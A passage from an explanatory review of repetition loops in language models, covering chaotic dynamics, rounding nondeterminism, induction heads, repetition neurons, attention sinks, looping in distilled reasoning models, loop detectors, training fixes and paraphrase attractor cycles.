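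Jones found chaos in both small and large models, testing 15 models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models in one set of scans. With steering, 21 percent of the settings in a selected region were chaotic in Llama-3.3-70B, but Jones confirmed chaos at only 6 of 1,024 settings in Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion version on all eight prompts tested.

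Chaos also did not depend on philosophical content. In the smallest model, steering in a random direction produced at least as much chaos as steering towards philosophy. All 19 prompts that Jones tried produced some chaos, including prompts made of a single random vector instead of words. However, the prompt strongly affected which settings were chaotic.

### A regular text with chaos underneath

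At one setting of the smallest model, the most probable tokens formed a cycle of seven: "I", "!", "Yes", "heels", a double line break, "pee" and another double line break. The cycle repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps that Jones measured. A reader who saw only the text would conclude that the model was stuck in a loop.

The state behind the text never repeated during those steps. At the last position in the cycle, for instance, the double line break was always the most likely token, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without settling into a pattern. The Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, or about 0.64 per cycle, so a tiny difference between two runs would nearly double each cycle.

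The text can stay regular because it shows only the most probable token at each step, while the average fed back into the model depends on every probability. Changes in the probabilities don't appear in the text as long as the same token remains the most probable. This happened repeatedly. Along one line of 1,400 temperatures, generation was chaotic at 182, and at 65 of those the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps.

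Regular text therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics are regular in a system that feeds back more than its printed words. This matters when monitoring models that reason with averaged embeddings, because the printed tokens leave out most of what drives the next step. In ordinary generation, however, the sampler feeds back the printed token itself, so two runs that have printed the same text from the same prompt have the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding errors.

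### When rounding errors change the text

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Servers usually process requests in batches, and graphics processors may add numbers in a different but equally valid order when the batch size changes. The same request can then give slightly different logits depending on what else the server is processing.

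Jones cites *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, as do Jaca and colleagues, who say it shows that such effects can make a model's outputs diverge. To test whether this divergence depends on the dynamics, Jones ran each of 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic ones twice from the same start in the smallest model, changing only the batch layout. By the last 500 of the 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens of the two runs differed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones.

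The underlying states show the same contrast in larger models. The table gives the number of loops whose two runs diverged by more than 1 percent.

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Periodic loops that separated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, the measured times were also close to those predicted from the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ should take about 107 steps to grow to 1 percent. When Jones kept the batch layout fixed, the two runs were identical to the last digit.

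However, these tests used 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than what language models usually run on. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. Rounding errors are so large that the difference between the two kinds of loop disappears.

The effect of batch size on answers depended strongly on the decoding method. Jones gave 256 school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 16 and then of 8. The switch changed 21 percent of answers with Soft Thinking and 2.3 percent with ordinary greedy decoding. Averaging the embeddings doesn't seem to be the main cause, because 17.6 percent of answers still changed when the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token. That procedure also solved fewer than a third of the problems, while greedy decoding solved 89 percent.

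Three reasoning models that sampled ordinary tokens changed between 10 and 22 percent of their answers, but none of these changes came on the 477 problems that both runs finished within the length limits. In a later test with a longer limit, one model still changed 17 percent of its answers, so it remains unclear how often rounding affects reasoning that finishes without being cut off.

Chaos in the averaged loop doesn't seem to predict mistakes in ordinary generation either. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts where its averaged loop was chaotic, but the difference almost disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

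## What happens inside the network during repetition

A loop continues as long as the sampler keeps picking the token that extends it. That token's logit is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, so researchers can measure how much each part contributes to it. They can also switch a part off and see whether the text still repeats.

### How a network copies its own text

The models in these studies are transformers, in which each layer adds to every token's hidden state. The final hidden state of the latest token determines the logits for the next one. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which work on one token's hidden state at a time.

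An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token i, and a key vector k and a value vector v for every token up to and including i. It then takes a weighted average of the values, with these weights:

weight on token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax again, so the weights add up to one.

Some attention heads specialise in copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that raises the logit of token B when the current token is A and A was followed by B earlier in the context. In small models, this takes two heads. One, in an earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions where that record matches the current token and copies the token at those positions.

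Suppose a text opens with "The bus was late." and the model then happens to write "The" again. The induction head attends to "bus", because the information stored at that position shows that "The" came before it, and raises the logit of "bus". If the sampler picks "bus", the same process promotes "was", then "late", then the full stop. The head did not supply the second "The" that made the loop possible, because there was no earlier full stop to copy from. After the second full stop, it can copy the "The" that followed the first. Every token in the phrase now has a successor to copy, so the head can keep the loop going indefinitely.

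Further copies can strengthen the effect. For example, if a 20-token loop follows 200 tokens of other text, and a head gives each matching position a score (the exponent in the formula) 4 higher than any other position, then after c complete copies the share of its attention on the right token is c·e⁴ / (c·e⁴ + 19c + 200).

| Complete copies in the context | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
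| Attention on the right token | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The share rises quickly at first, like the measured probabilities of repeated phrases. It never passes 0.74, because each copy also adds 19 tokens that don't match.

Real induction heads behave less uniformly. Saanum (2025) gave a language model a phrase from Shakespeare repeated seven times and compared four induction heads. One attended mostly to the latest copy, one to the first, one to all of them, and one to the tokens surrounding each match. Only the head that attended to every copy resembles the one in the calculation. When Saanum scrambled the words of the third copy, two of the heads stopped attending to it.

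*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines sentences in which an item appears twice in a list of alternatives, as France does in the title. The main induction heads of Llama-2-7B attended strongly to the repeated item in the sentences of interest but not in control sentences, so whether these heads copy depends on the wider context as well as on an earlier occurrence.

### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

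If induction heads need something to copy, the start of a loop may have a different cause from its continuation. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) tested this by making a model produce the same loop in two ways.

Mahaut and Franzon cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one with greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. In 82 percent of cases, the model fell into a loop, typically about 25 tokens long. In the natural condition, the prompt was all the text up to the point where the loop began. In the other condition, they replaced that text with just two copies of the looping phrase, such as a statement that ruthenium complexes are better catalysts than iridium complexes. They call this the in-context learning condition because the model has to pick up the task of copying from examples in its prompt.

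To see what the attention heads were doing, researchers translated each head's output into logits and compared the logit for the token that would continue the loop with the logit for the most likely token that would break it. The difference is roughly that head's contribution to the model's overall logit gap between the two tokens, and a positive value favours the loop.

| | After natural text | After pasted copies |
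|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first cycles | High | Low, then rising sharply |
| Heads that favour the loop | Most heads, to varying degrees | A few heads, with most near zero |
| Heads that oppose the loop | None to a significant degree | Several, and more with each cycle |
| Head 12 in layer 8 | About 0.15 | Negative |
| Head 2 in layer 10 | Below 0.05 | About 0.15 |

Two other heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After natural text, they became active abruptly at the second cycle, when the context first contained two identical sequences. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops begin through some other mechanism and that the first few repetitions then trigger copying. The two conditions also grew more alike in later cycles, when the model was highly confident in both.

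The difference in early confidence is weaker evidence than the difference in attention heads. After natural text, the first cycle consists of tokens the model chose as the most probable, so high confidence is almost guaranteed. In the other condition, the same phrase appears without the text that made it likely, so some of the gap in confidence comes from the prompt design.

Across the dataset, replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling tended to change the wording of natural loops, while pasted loops tended to keep theirs, especially when the prompt contained many copies. For example, one natural prompt advertised a free download of a Justice League film. Greedy decoding led to an endless advertisement for *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. With p = 0.2, the model looped on the Justice League film instead, and with p = 1 it didn't loop. When the prompt already contained copies of the *Mortal Kombat*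 line, the model repeated that line at every value of p tested.

These differences may depend on model size. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B looked more like Pythia-1.4B, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision on only 1,000 sentences and consider its results less reliable. Reading a head's output doesn't show whether the loop would have stopped without that head.

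The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition from pasted copies depends on a specialised circuit of attention heads and neurons that develops late in training. Induction heads, however, first appear abruptly early in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when they appear, regardless of the model's size. The late development may therefore consist of heads and neurons becoming more specialised after copying has begun.

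Some repetition does not require a copying circuit. The strings of "the the the" that Nakaishi and colleagues saw early in training could come from a model that has learned only which words are common. At low temperature, such a model would choose the most common word every time.

A single cause for all repetition therefore looks unlikely. This limits how far we can apply the findings of Xu and colleagues and of Chen and Wang, who measured self-reinforcement by pasting copies into the context. Their results probably describe established loops well, since the two conditions converge after several cycles, but are less informative about why a model starts repeating itself in the middle of ordinary text.

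### Switching components on and off

The most direct way to test a component is to change it while the model runs. Researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or another neutral value, or they can weaken or strengthen its output.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* summarises 2025 work by Wang and colleagues on "induction head toxicity". In their theory, induction heads come to outweigh the other heads in determining the logits, and the model's probabilities then collapse onto the token that continues the pattern. Wang and colleagues reduced the output of the induction heads, a method called descaling.

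Descaling could work because contributions to a logit roughly add up. Suppose the induction heads add 6 to the logit gap between the repeated token and one competing token, and all other parts subtract 1. The gap is 5, so at T = 1 the chance of leaving the loop through the competing token is 0.7 percent per step. Halving the induction heads' contribution reduces the gap to 2 and raises that chance to 12 percent. But if many heads each contribute a little, as Mahaut and Franzon found after natural text, weakening a few of them would achieve much less. Descaling should therefore work better on loops that have already run for a few cycles than on loops that are just starting.

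The main worry about weakening induction heads is that models also use them to learn from examples in a prompt. The same survey cites Crosbie and Shutova (2025), who disabled the attention patterns of these heads and concluded that the heads are fundamental to this ability. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which compute a compact representation of the task instead of copying tokens. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, weakening induction heads may harm this ability less than Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest, though it could still impair tasks that require exact copying, such as quoting a document.

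Hiraoka and Inui, in *Repetition Neurons* (2024), had models generate repetitive texts and identified the neurons whose activity changed most after the repetition began. These neurons became more active as the repetition continued. This alone doesn't show that they cause the repetition, because neurons that merely respond to repeated text would show the same pattern.

Hiraoka and Inui therefore switched the repetition neurons on artificially. This caused more repetition than switching on randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that repetition neurons help cause it. But switching on the random neurons also caused a lot of repetition, so part of the effect may be general damage to the network. Switching on the repetition neurons also worsened perplexity.

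In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons were most common in some of the same layers as induction heads, but Hiraoka and Inui found no strong match in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B. A later study, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablated both, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The loss in the model's ability to learn from examples depended on the depth of the ablated neurons. In layers near the output, removing repetition neurons had a similar effect on this ability to removing induction heads. According to the survey's interpretation of the study, the neurons often amplify a copying signal that they receive from the heads.

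Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, with each feature intended to have one meaning. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) applies this approach to repetition. Like experiments on neurons, experiments on features need a control that boosts an unrelated feature by the same amount. If that also makes the text repeat, the effect isn't specific to the original feature.

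Training can also discourage copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models with one billion parameters that received no training signal from any token an induction head could have predicted correctly. When continuing the second copy of a random sequence of tokens, these models were 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary model under one version of the training and 89 percent less accurate under another. They also did worse on nearly all tasks that required extracting an answer from the prompt. Much of the ability to continue a repeated sequence therefore comes from the incentive to copy during training, but the test did not measure how often a model starts a loop in its own writing.

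Ablation has a similar limitation. If researchers remove a component once the text is already repeating and the loop stops, the component was helping to sustain the loop but may not have started it. In the bus example, removing the induction head after the second sentence could end the loop, even though the head had no part in choosing the second "The". To find out what starts loops, researchers would have to ablate the component before any phrase has repeated and then count how many texts fall into loops.

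If a loop continues after a component is ablated, that component may still have contributed to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when researchers ablate a single head, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. This compensation is imperfect and varies from prompt to prompt. Perhaps 30 percent of it comes from the step that rescales the hidden state, which boosts the remaining contributions when one is removed. Removing induction heads can even increase repetition over short distances, possibly because a model with less access to its context falls back on common words.

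### When a model can't keep repeating one word

A model asked to repeat a single word many times may comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. This looks like the opposite of a loop. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace it to a different mechanism, the attention sink.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve, its attention must go somewhere. The sink absorbs that attention while adding little to the head's output, which seems to help models write fluently.

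In Llama-2, the sink forms in two stages. The heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has none before it, so it can only attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive hidden state. In a nearby layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this state by adding very large numbers to it. Later layers then attend strongly to the first token. Yona and colleagues found similar sink neurons in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral. Setting these neurons' output to zero shrank the unusually large hidden states of both the first token and long runs of a repeated token.

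Repeated words can trigger the same neurons as the first token of a text because attention takes an average. If every token in the context is "poem", the first layer averages identical value vectors and gets the same result as for a single "poem". A token's position affects only the weights of the average, so it can't change the result. In practice, a few other tokens, such as the user's instruction, precede the repeated word, but their share shrinks as the word repeats. With equal weights, a ten-token instruction would make up 17 percent of the average after 50 repetitions and 1 percent after 1,000. The network then treats each repeated word as if it were the first token, and the repeated words attract attention that should go elsewhere. Depending on the model, this took between several hundred and several thousand repetitions.

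As a test, Yona and colleagues edited the model so that a sink neuron could respond only to the true first token. For all later tokens, they fixed its value at the one it had for the second token. In examples with Llama-2, this prevented the drift. On five standard benchmarks, the edit changed the scores of Llama-1, Llama-2 and Mistral by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, but Mistral's score fell slightly on all five benchmarks, so the edit may slightly harm performance.

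The explanation is incomplete. In Llama-2, repeating some words, such as "dust", produced no attention sink. The way the first attention layer marks the first token was also specific to Llama-2, so other models must mark it differently.

Yona and colleagues prove that as a word repeats indefinitely, the network's final hidden state approaches the one it would have after that word alone. The logits must then approach those for a one-word text, which has no repetition to continue. Self-reinforcement would therefore have to fade eventually in a loop of a single word. The proof does not cover loops of several different tokens, which include most of those that Mahaut and Franzon studied.

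## Why reasoning models loop

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and much of it restates the problem, checks earlier steps or starts again. Loops had become rare in chat models such as ChatGPT by 2023, but they returned with reasoning models. The text used in training explains a good part of both changes.

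Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, divided each of five text collections into six parts according to how often passages repeated pairs of words, then trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each collection, more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output under greedy decoding. Repetitive passages may also differ from others in subject or style, so the researchers trained further models on whole collections while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the attention mechanism. This also substantially reduced repetition in the output.

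They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different sets of instructions and answers:

| Fine-tuning text | Repeated pairs in that text | Repeated pairs in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a standard instruction set | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and a set built from Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| The Wikipedia set alone | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Learning to follow instructions was therefore not enough to stop the repetition, but training on answers with little repetition helped.

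Chains of thought contain a lot of repetition. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. Loops of whole statements occurred in 4 to 45 percent of answers from open reasoning models, but in under 3 percent of those from base and instruction-tuned models. Loops of digits were common in all three groups. Some of these digit loops may be harmless, because the decimal expansion of a fraction eventually repeats.

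### Small models and hard problems

The most detailed measurements come from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, by Pipis, Garg and colleagues. They tested models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose.

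| Model | Answers that looped under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The definition is strict so that it excludes harmless repetition, such as a formula that the model uses several times. A threshold of 10 tokens and 10 appearances would raise the figure for OpenThinker3-1.5B to 84 percent, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless.

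Under greedy decoding, the 20 answers to a problem differ only through rounding errors, so each figure is based on roughly 60 independent cases, not 1,200. The largest differences are still far too large to be due to chance. The OpenThinker3 and distilled Qwen models showed the same pattern on 198 science questions.

Harder problems also produced more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of the hardest third and 13 percent of the easiest third. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

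The OpenThinker3 models are distilled students of QwQ-32B, meaning that their developers trained them on text the larger model had written. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher under the same settings. This would be true even if the teacher had written the training text at a higher temperature, because temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. Developers may also filter the text, but that would normally remove loops. The gap between 30 and 4 percent therefore points to errors in what the student learned.

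Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict this. But their totals combine two opposite trends as models grow. In Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10.4 percent of answers at 8 billion parameters to 4.3 percent at 32 billion, while digit loops rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. Statement loops also fell with size in the distilled Qwen models. A distilled version of Qwen3-8B looped about half as often as Qwen's own 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, so a distilled model can learn well enough to avoid many loops.

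### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways learning errors could cause loops. In one, the student can't identify the right next step. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Restating is easy to learn because the fact is already in the context. But the right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five plausible steps this problem needs.

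Out of 1,000 such points in the training text, 300 continue with a restatement and 700 with a useful step. If the five steps are equally common, each appears 140 times. A student that can't tell the problems apart can do no better than match these overall frequencies. In symbols, if q₀ is its probability of restating and qᵢ its probability of taking step i, the average training loss is

loss = −0.3 log q₀ − 0.7 × (1/5) Σ log qᵢ

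This is lowest when q₀ = 0.3 and each qᵢ = 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, although the teacher gave progress more than twice the probability of restating. After the restatement, the student has nearly the same probabilities for its next step, so it is likely to restate the fact again.

In general, if the teacher restates with probability p and the student cannot tell n steps apart, the student gives each step a probability of (1 − p)/n. Restating is then more likely than any one of those steps whenever n is larger than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3, three steps are enough, while p = 0.05 requires 20. This may be why instruction-tuned models loop less, since the answers they learn from contain far fewer restatements and fresh starts.

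The argument treats each step as a single choice, but a model generates one token at a time. If all five useful steps began with the word "So", that word would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it over the restatement. The proposition applies most directly when the competing steps begin with different tokens.

Pipis and colleagues therefore also tested it on an artificial task in which every step is one token. A small network with about 85 million parameters reads a map given as a list of connections. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The network has to write a walk from the start to the goal. Only the junction is difficult, because choosing the right branch means tracing the branches to their ends.

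In the training walks, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would walk straight to the goal. The trained network mostly bounced between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time. Picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time. On a map with shorter branches, the network learned which branch to take, and the loops nearly disappeared.

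Something similar seems to happen in real chains of thought. On a problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This is only one problem, but the result fits the idea that the student assigns too little probability to steps that make progress.

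### Mistakes that come back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the map task, the training walks chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but it tended to favour the same branches each time it returned. Its top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80 percent of the time.

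Greedy decoding turns even a slight preference into a certainty, so the network kept going down the same one or two branches. It reached the goal in 44 percent of cases, about as often as a walker who tried only two of the five branches. Copying its earlier choice can't fully explain this behaviour, because the network's second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60 percent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never took it.

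The two problems can combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks chose the right one half the time and otherwise picked one of four wrong ones, each with a probability of 0.125. Suppose the network can't distinguish between the branches, except for a wrong one it has already tried. It should give that branch 0.125 and split the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The failed branch is then the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding picks it again. In this version, under greedy decoding, the network visited the branch it chose most often an average of 17 times per walk.

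OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the error several times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the error in all five of its attempts. The student later got stuck again, listing the same sums of three digits. When the teacher took over at that point, it got stuck too in all five attempts, so a context full of confused reasoning can apparently cause even a better model to get stuck.

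The map task also suggests one reason loops reinforce themselves. The researchers added a few training walks, one in a thousand, that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. The network's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those walks it stayed roughly constant. The increase is reasonable because fewer than one in a thousand ordinary walks jump back from the junction six times in a row, so after six jumps the context looks more like one of the added looping walks.

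### Why a higher temperature leaves chains too long

The example with five confusable steps also shows what temperature can and can't do. The table compares the confused student with a perfect learner at different temperatures, with each step treated as one token.

| Temperature | Confused student restates | Confused student takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
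| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop but doesn't help it identify the right step. At T = 1, the student takes the right step about one time in seven, and the probability never exceeds one in six, even at very high temperatures. Otherwise, it restates something or follows a wrong idea, and the chain grows longer.

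In the map task, the length of the walks depended on the size of the learning errors. The network with the difficult junction was trained on some walks that explored wrong branches. At T = 1, its own walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The network that had only learned slightly uneven preferences wrote walks of about 30 tokens, the same as a perfect learner. Higher temperatures fixed small errors almost completely, but large errors still added many steps.

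Developers nevertheless rely on temperature. Qwen's developers tell users not to use greedy decoding when Qwen3 is reasoning, because it can cause endless repetition. DeepSeek recommends a higher temperature for its newer V4 Pro than it did for R1. Together AI, a company that hosts models, gives the figure as 1.0 and says lower values can make the reasoning collapse.

### Detecting loops early

Software that could predict a loop could stop the model before it generates thousands of useless tokens. In the loops that Duan and colleagues studied, ideas began to repeat before words did. They grouped sentences by the model's hidden states and found that a chain of thought started cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied. They used this to build an alarm that adds up small shifts in the hidden states and goes off when the total crosses a threshold.

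Their simple classifiers could also tell looping text from normal text with about 99 percent accuracy. That is weak evidence that they could detect a loop before it starts, because the looping examples came from loops that had already started.

How a study defines the start of a loop can make an alarm look better than it is. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) places the start at the first token of the first cycle, before any words have repeated. If a cycle is 300 tokens long and an alarm sounds 100 tokens into it, the alarm is 100 tokens late by this definition, but 200 tokens early if the loop is said to start at the first repeated token. For two of the model families, Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy answer would have ended, so the alarms may partly be measuring length.

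*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that models with longer chains of thought repeated more four-token sequences. Some increase is unavoidable in longer text, but Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) compared the 50 AIME chains that scored highest on its measure of degeneration with the 50 that scored lowest. The high-scoring chains were longer, more repetitive and more often wrong, and they switched between candidate answers far more often.

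Another approach is to edit the network's stored record of the context, as Farid had suggested. *LoopGuard* (2026) does this when some attention heads lock onto a short stretch of recent text. It reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points on tests designed to cause loops. However, it may miss loops whose wording keeps changing, which are common in chains of thought.

### Training against loops

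If errors in learning cause the loops, better training should remove them, and in the map task it did. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour unvisited branches. The network that had kept returning to the same branches then reached the goal every time under greedy decoding, without revisiting any. For a reasoning model, the equivalent would be to train on chains of thought that try something new after a failure.

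Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may not be enough. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 percent of its AIME answers under greedy decoding, and a version with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning looped in 45 percent. Training that explicitly penalises loops has worked much better. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports how often a small reasoning model looped after each stage of its training:

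| Stage | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included chains of thought | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought | 14.98% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty | 0.36% |

In the third stage, the developers generated six answers to each prompt. If any answer looped, the developers used a looping one as the worse answer, even when another scored lower for quality. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the repetition penalty from that of the rest of the reinforcement learning.

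A more targeted method trains the model only at the point where a loop begins. The method, described in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), finds the first token of the first repeat and trains the model to choose one of up to 20 alternatives instead. The rate of looping fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Too much of this training created new loops, so the developers stopped it early.

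Loops mostly started with ordinary words. In the company's own model, " the" began 11 percent of them, while "Wait" and "Alternatively" together began under 6 percent. Once the loops were gone, both models scored better at temperatures near zero than at 1. The perfect learner in the table behaves the same way, which suggests that reasoning models need high temperatures partly to make up for flaws in their training.

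*Know When to Stop* (2026) assigns credit to each segment of a reasoning chain separately, so training can discourage an unproductive segment without penalising a long solution as a whole. Repetition is one of its signals, along with hedging, abandoned approaches and contradictions.

Some loops may come from missing knowledge. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models to write long factual lists at a temperature of 0.7. With reasoning switched off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one of those seven, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. The effect of reasoning varied. With reasoning on, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire*, but it looped in none with reasoning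 off.

The researchers then edited a small part of each network. In the smallest model, reversing the output of a single neuron removed the loops on the original prompts. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the number of loops in 384 answers across four models from 46 to 12. Random edits of the same size didn't work as well in most of the models, but they did about as well as the chosen edits in the 26-billion-parameter model, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

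When the two larger models had more room to write, many of their remaining failures were of a different kind, in which they spent thousands of tokens correcting and rephrasing a fact they apparently couldn't recall. Lazaridis and colleagues haven't established the cause, but the proposition would predict this behavior in a model that can't make progress and can always restate what it has already written.

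## Models that rewrite their own text or talk to copies of themselves

Loops in a reasoning chain form within a single answer. Software can also feed a model's finished answer back to it as the next prompt, or pass messages between two copies of the model, a setup researchers call self-play. The text usually stays readable in both setups, so if the model settles into an attractor, it tends to be a coherent one, such as a recurring wording or subject.

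### Two paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous paraphrase. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, and the texts included 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs. In each round, the software generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6 and passed on the most probable one.

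The wording began to alternate, even though most sentences have a huge number of possible paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", and then returned to "serves as a safeguard".

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds, the periodicity score is

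τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

A τ score of 1 means every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone doesn't show that the texts alternate. But when the researchers compared every pair of rounds, the even-numbered texts resembled one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones.

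The period is probably two because a paraphrase must keep the meaning but change the words. If A is the model's most likely wording and B its second most likely, the model has to rewrite A as B, and it can then rewrite B as A. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous text and required a paraphrase that differed from both texts, the period became three.

These cycles are closer to true limit cycles than the loops in ordinary generation are, because each round starts with only the latest text, so the same state can recur. With sampling, though, later texts only approximately repeat earlier ones.

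The cycle also survived most attempts to break it:

| Change to the procedure | τ without the change | τ with the change |
|---|---|---|
| A long prompt demanding varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms, 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
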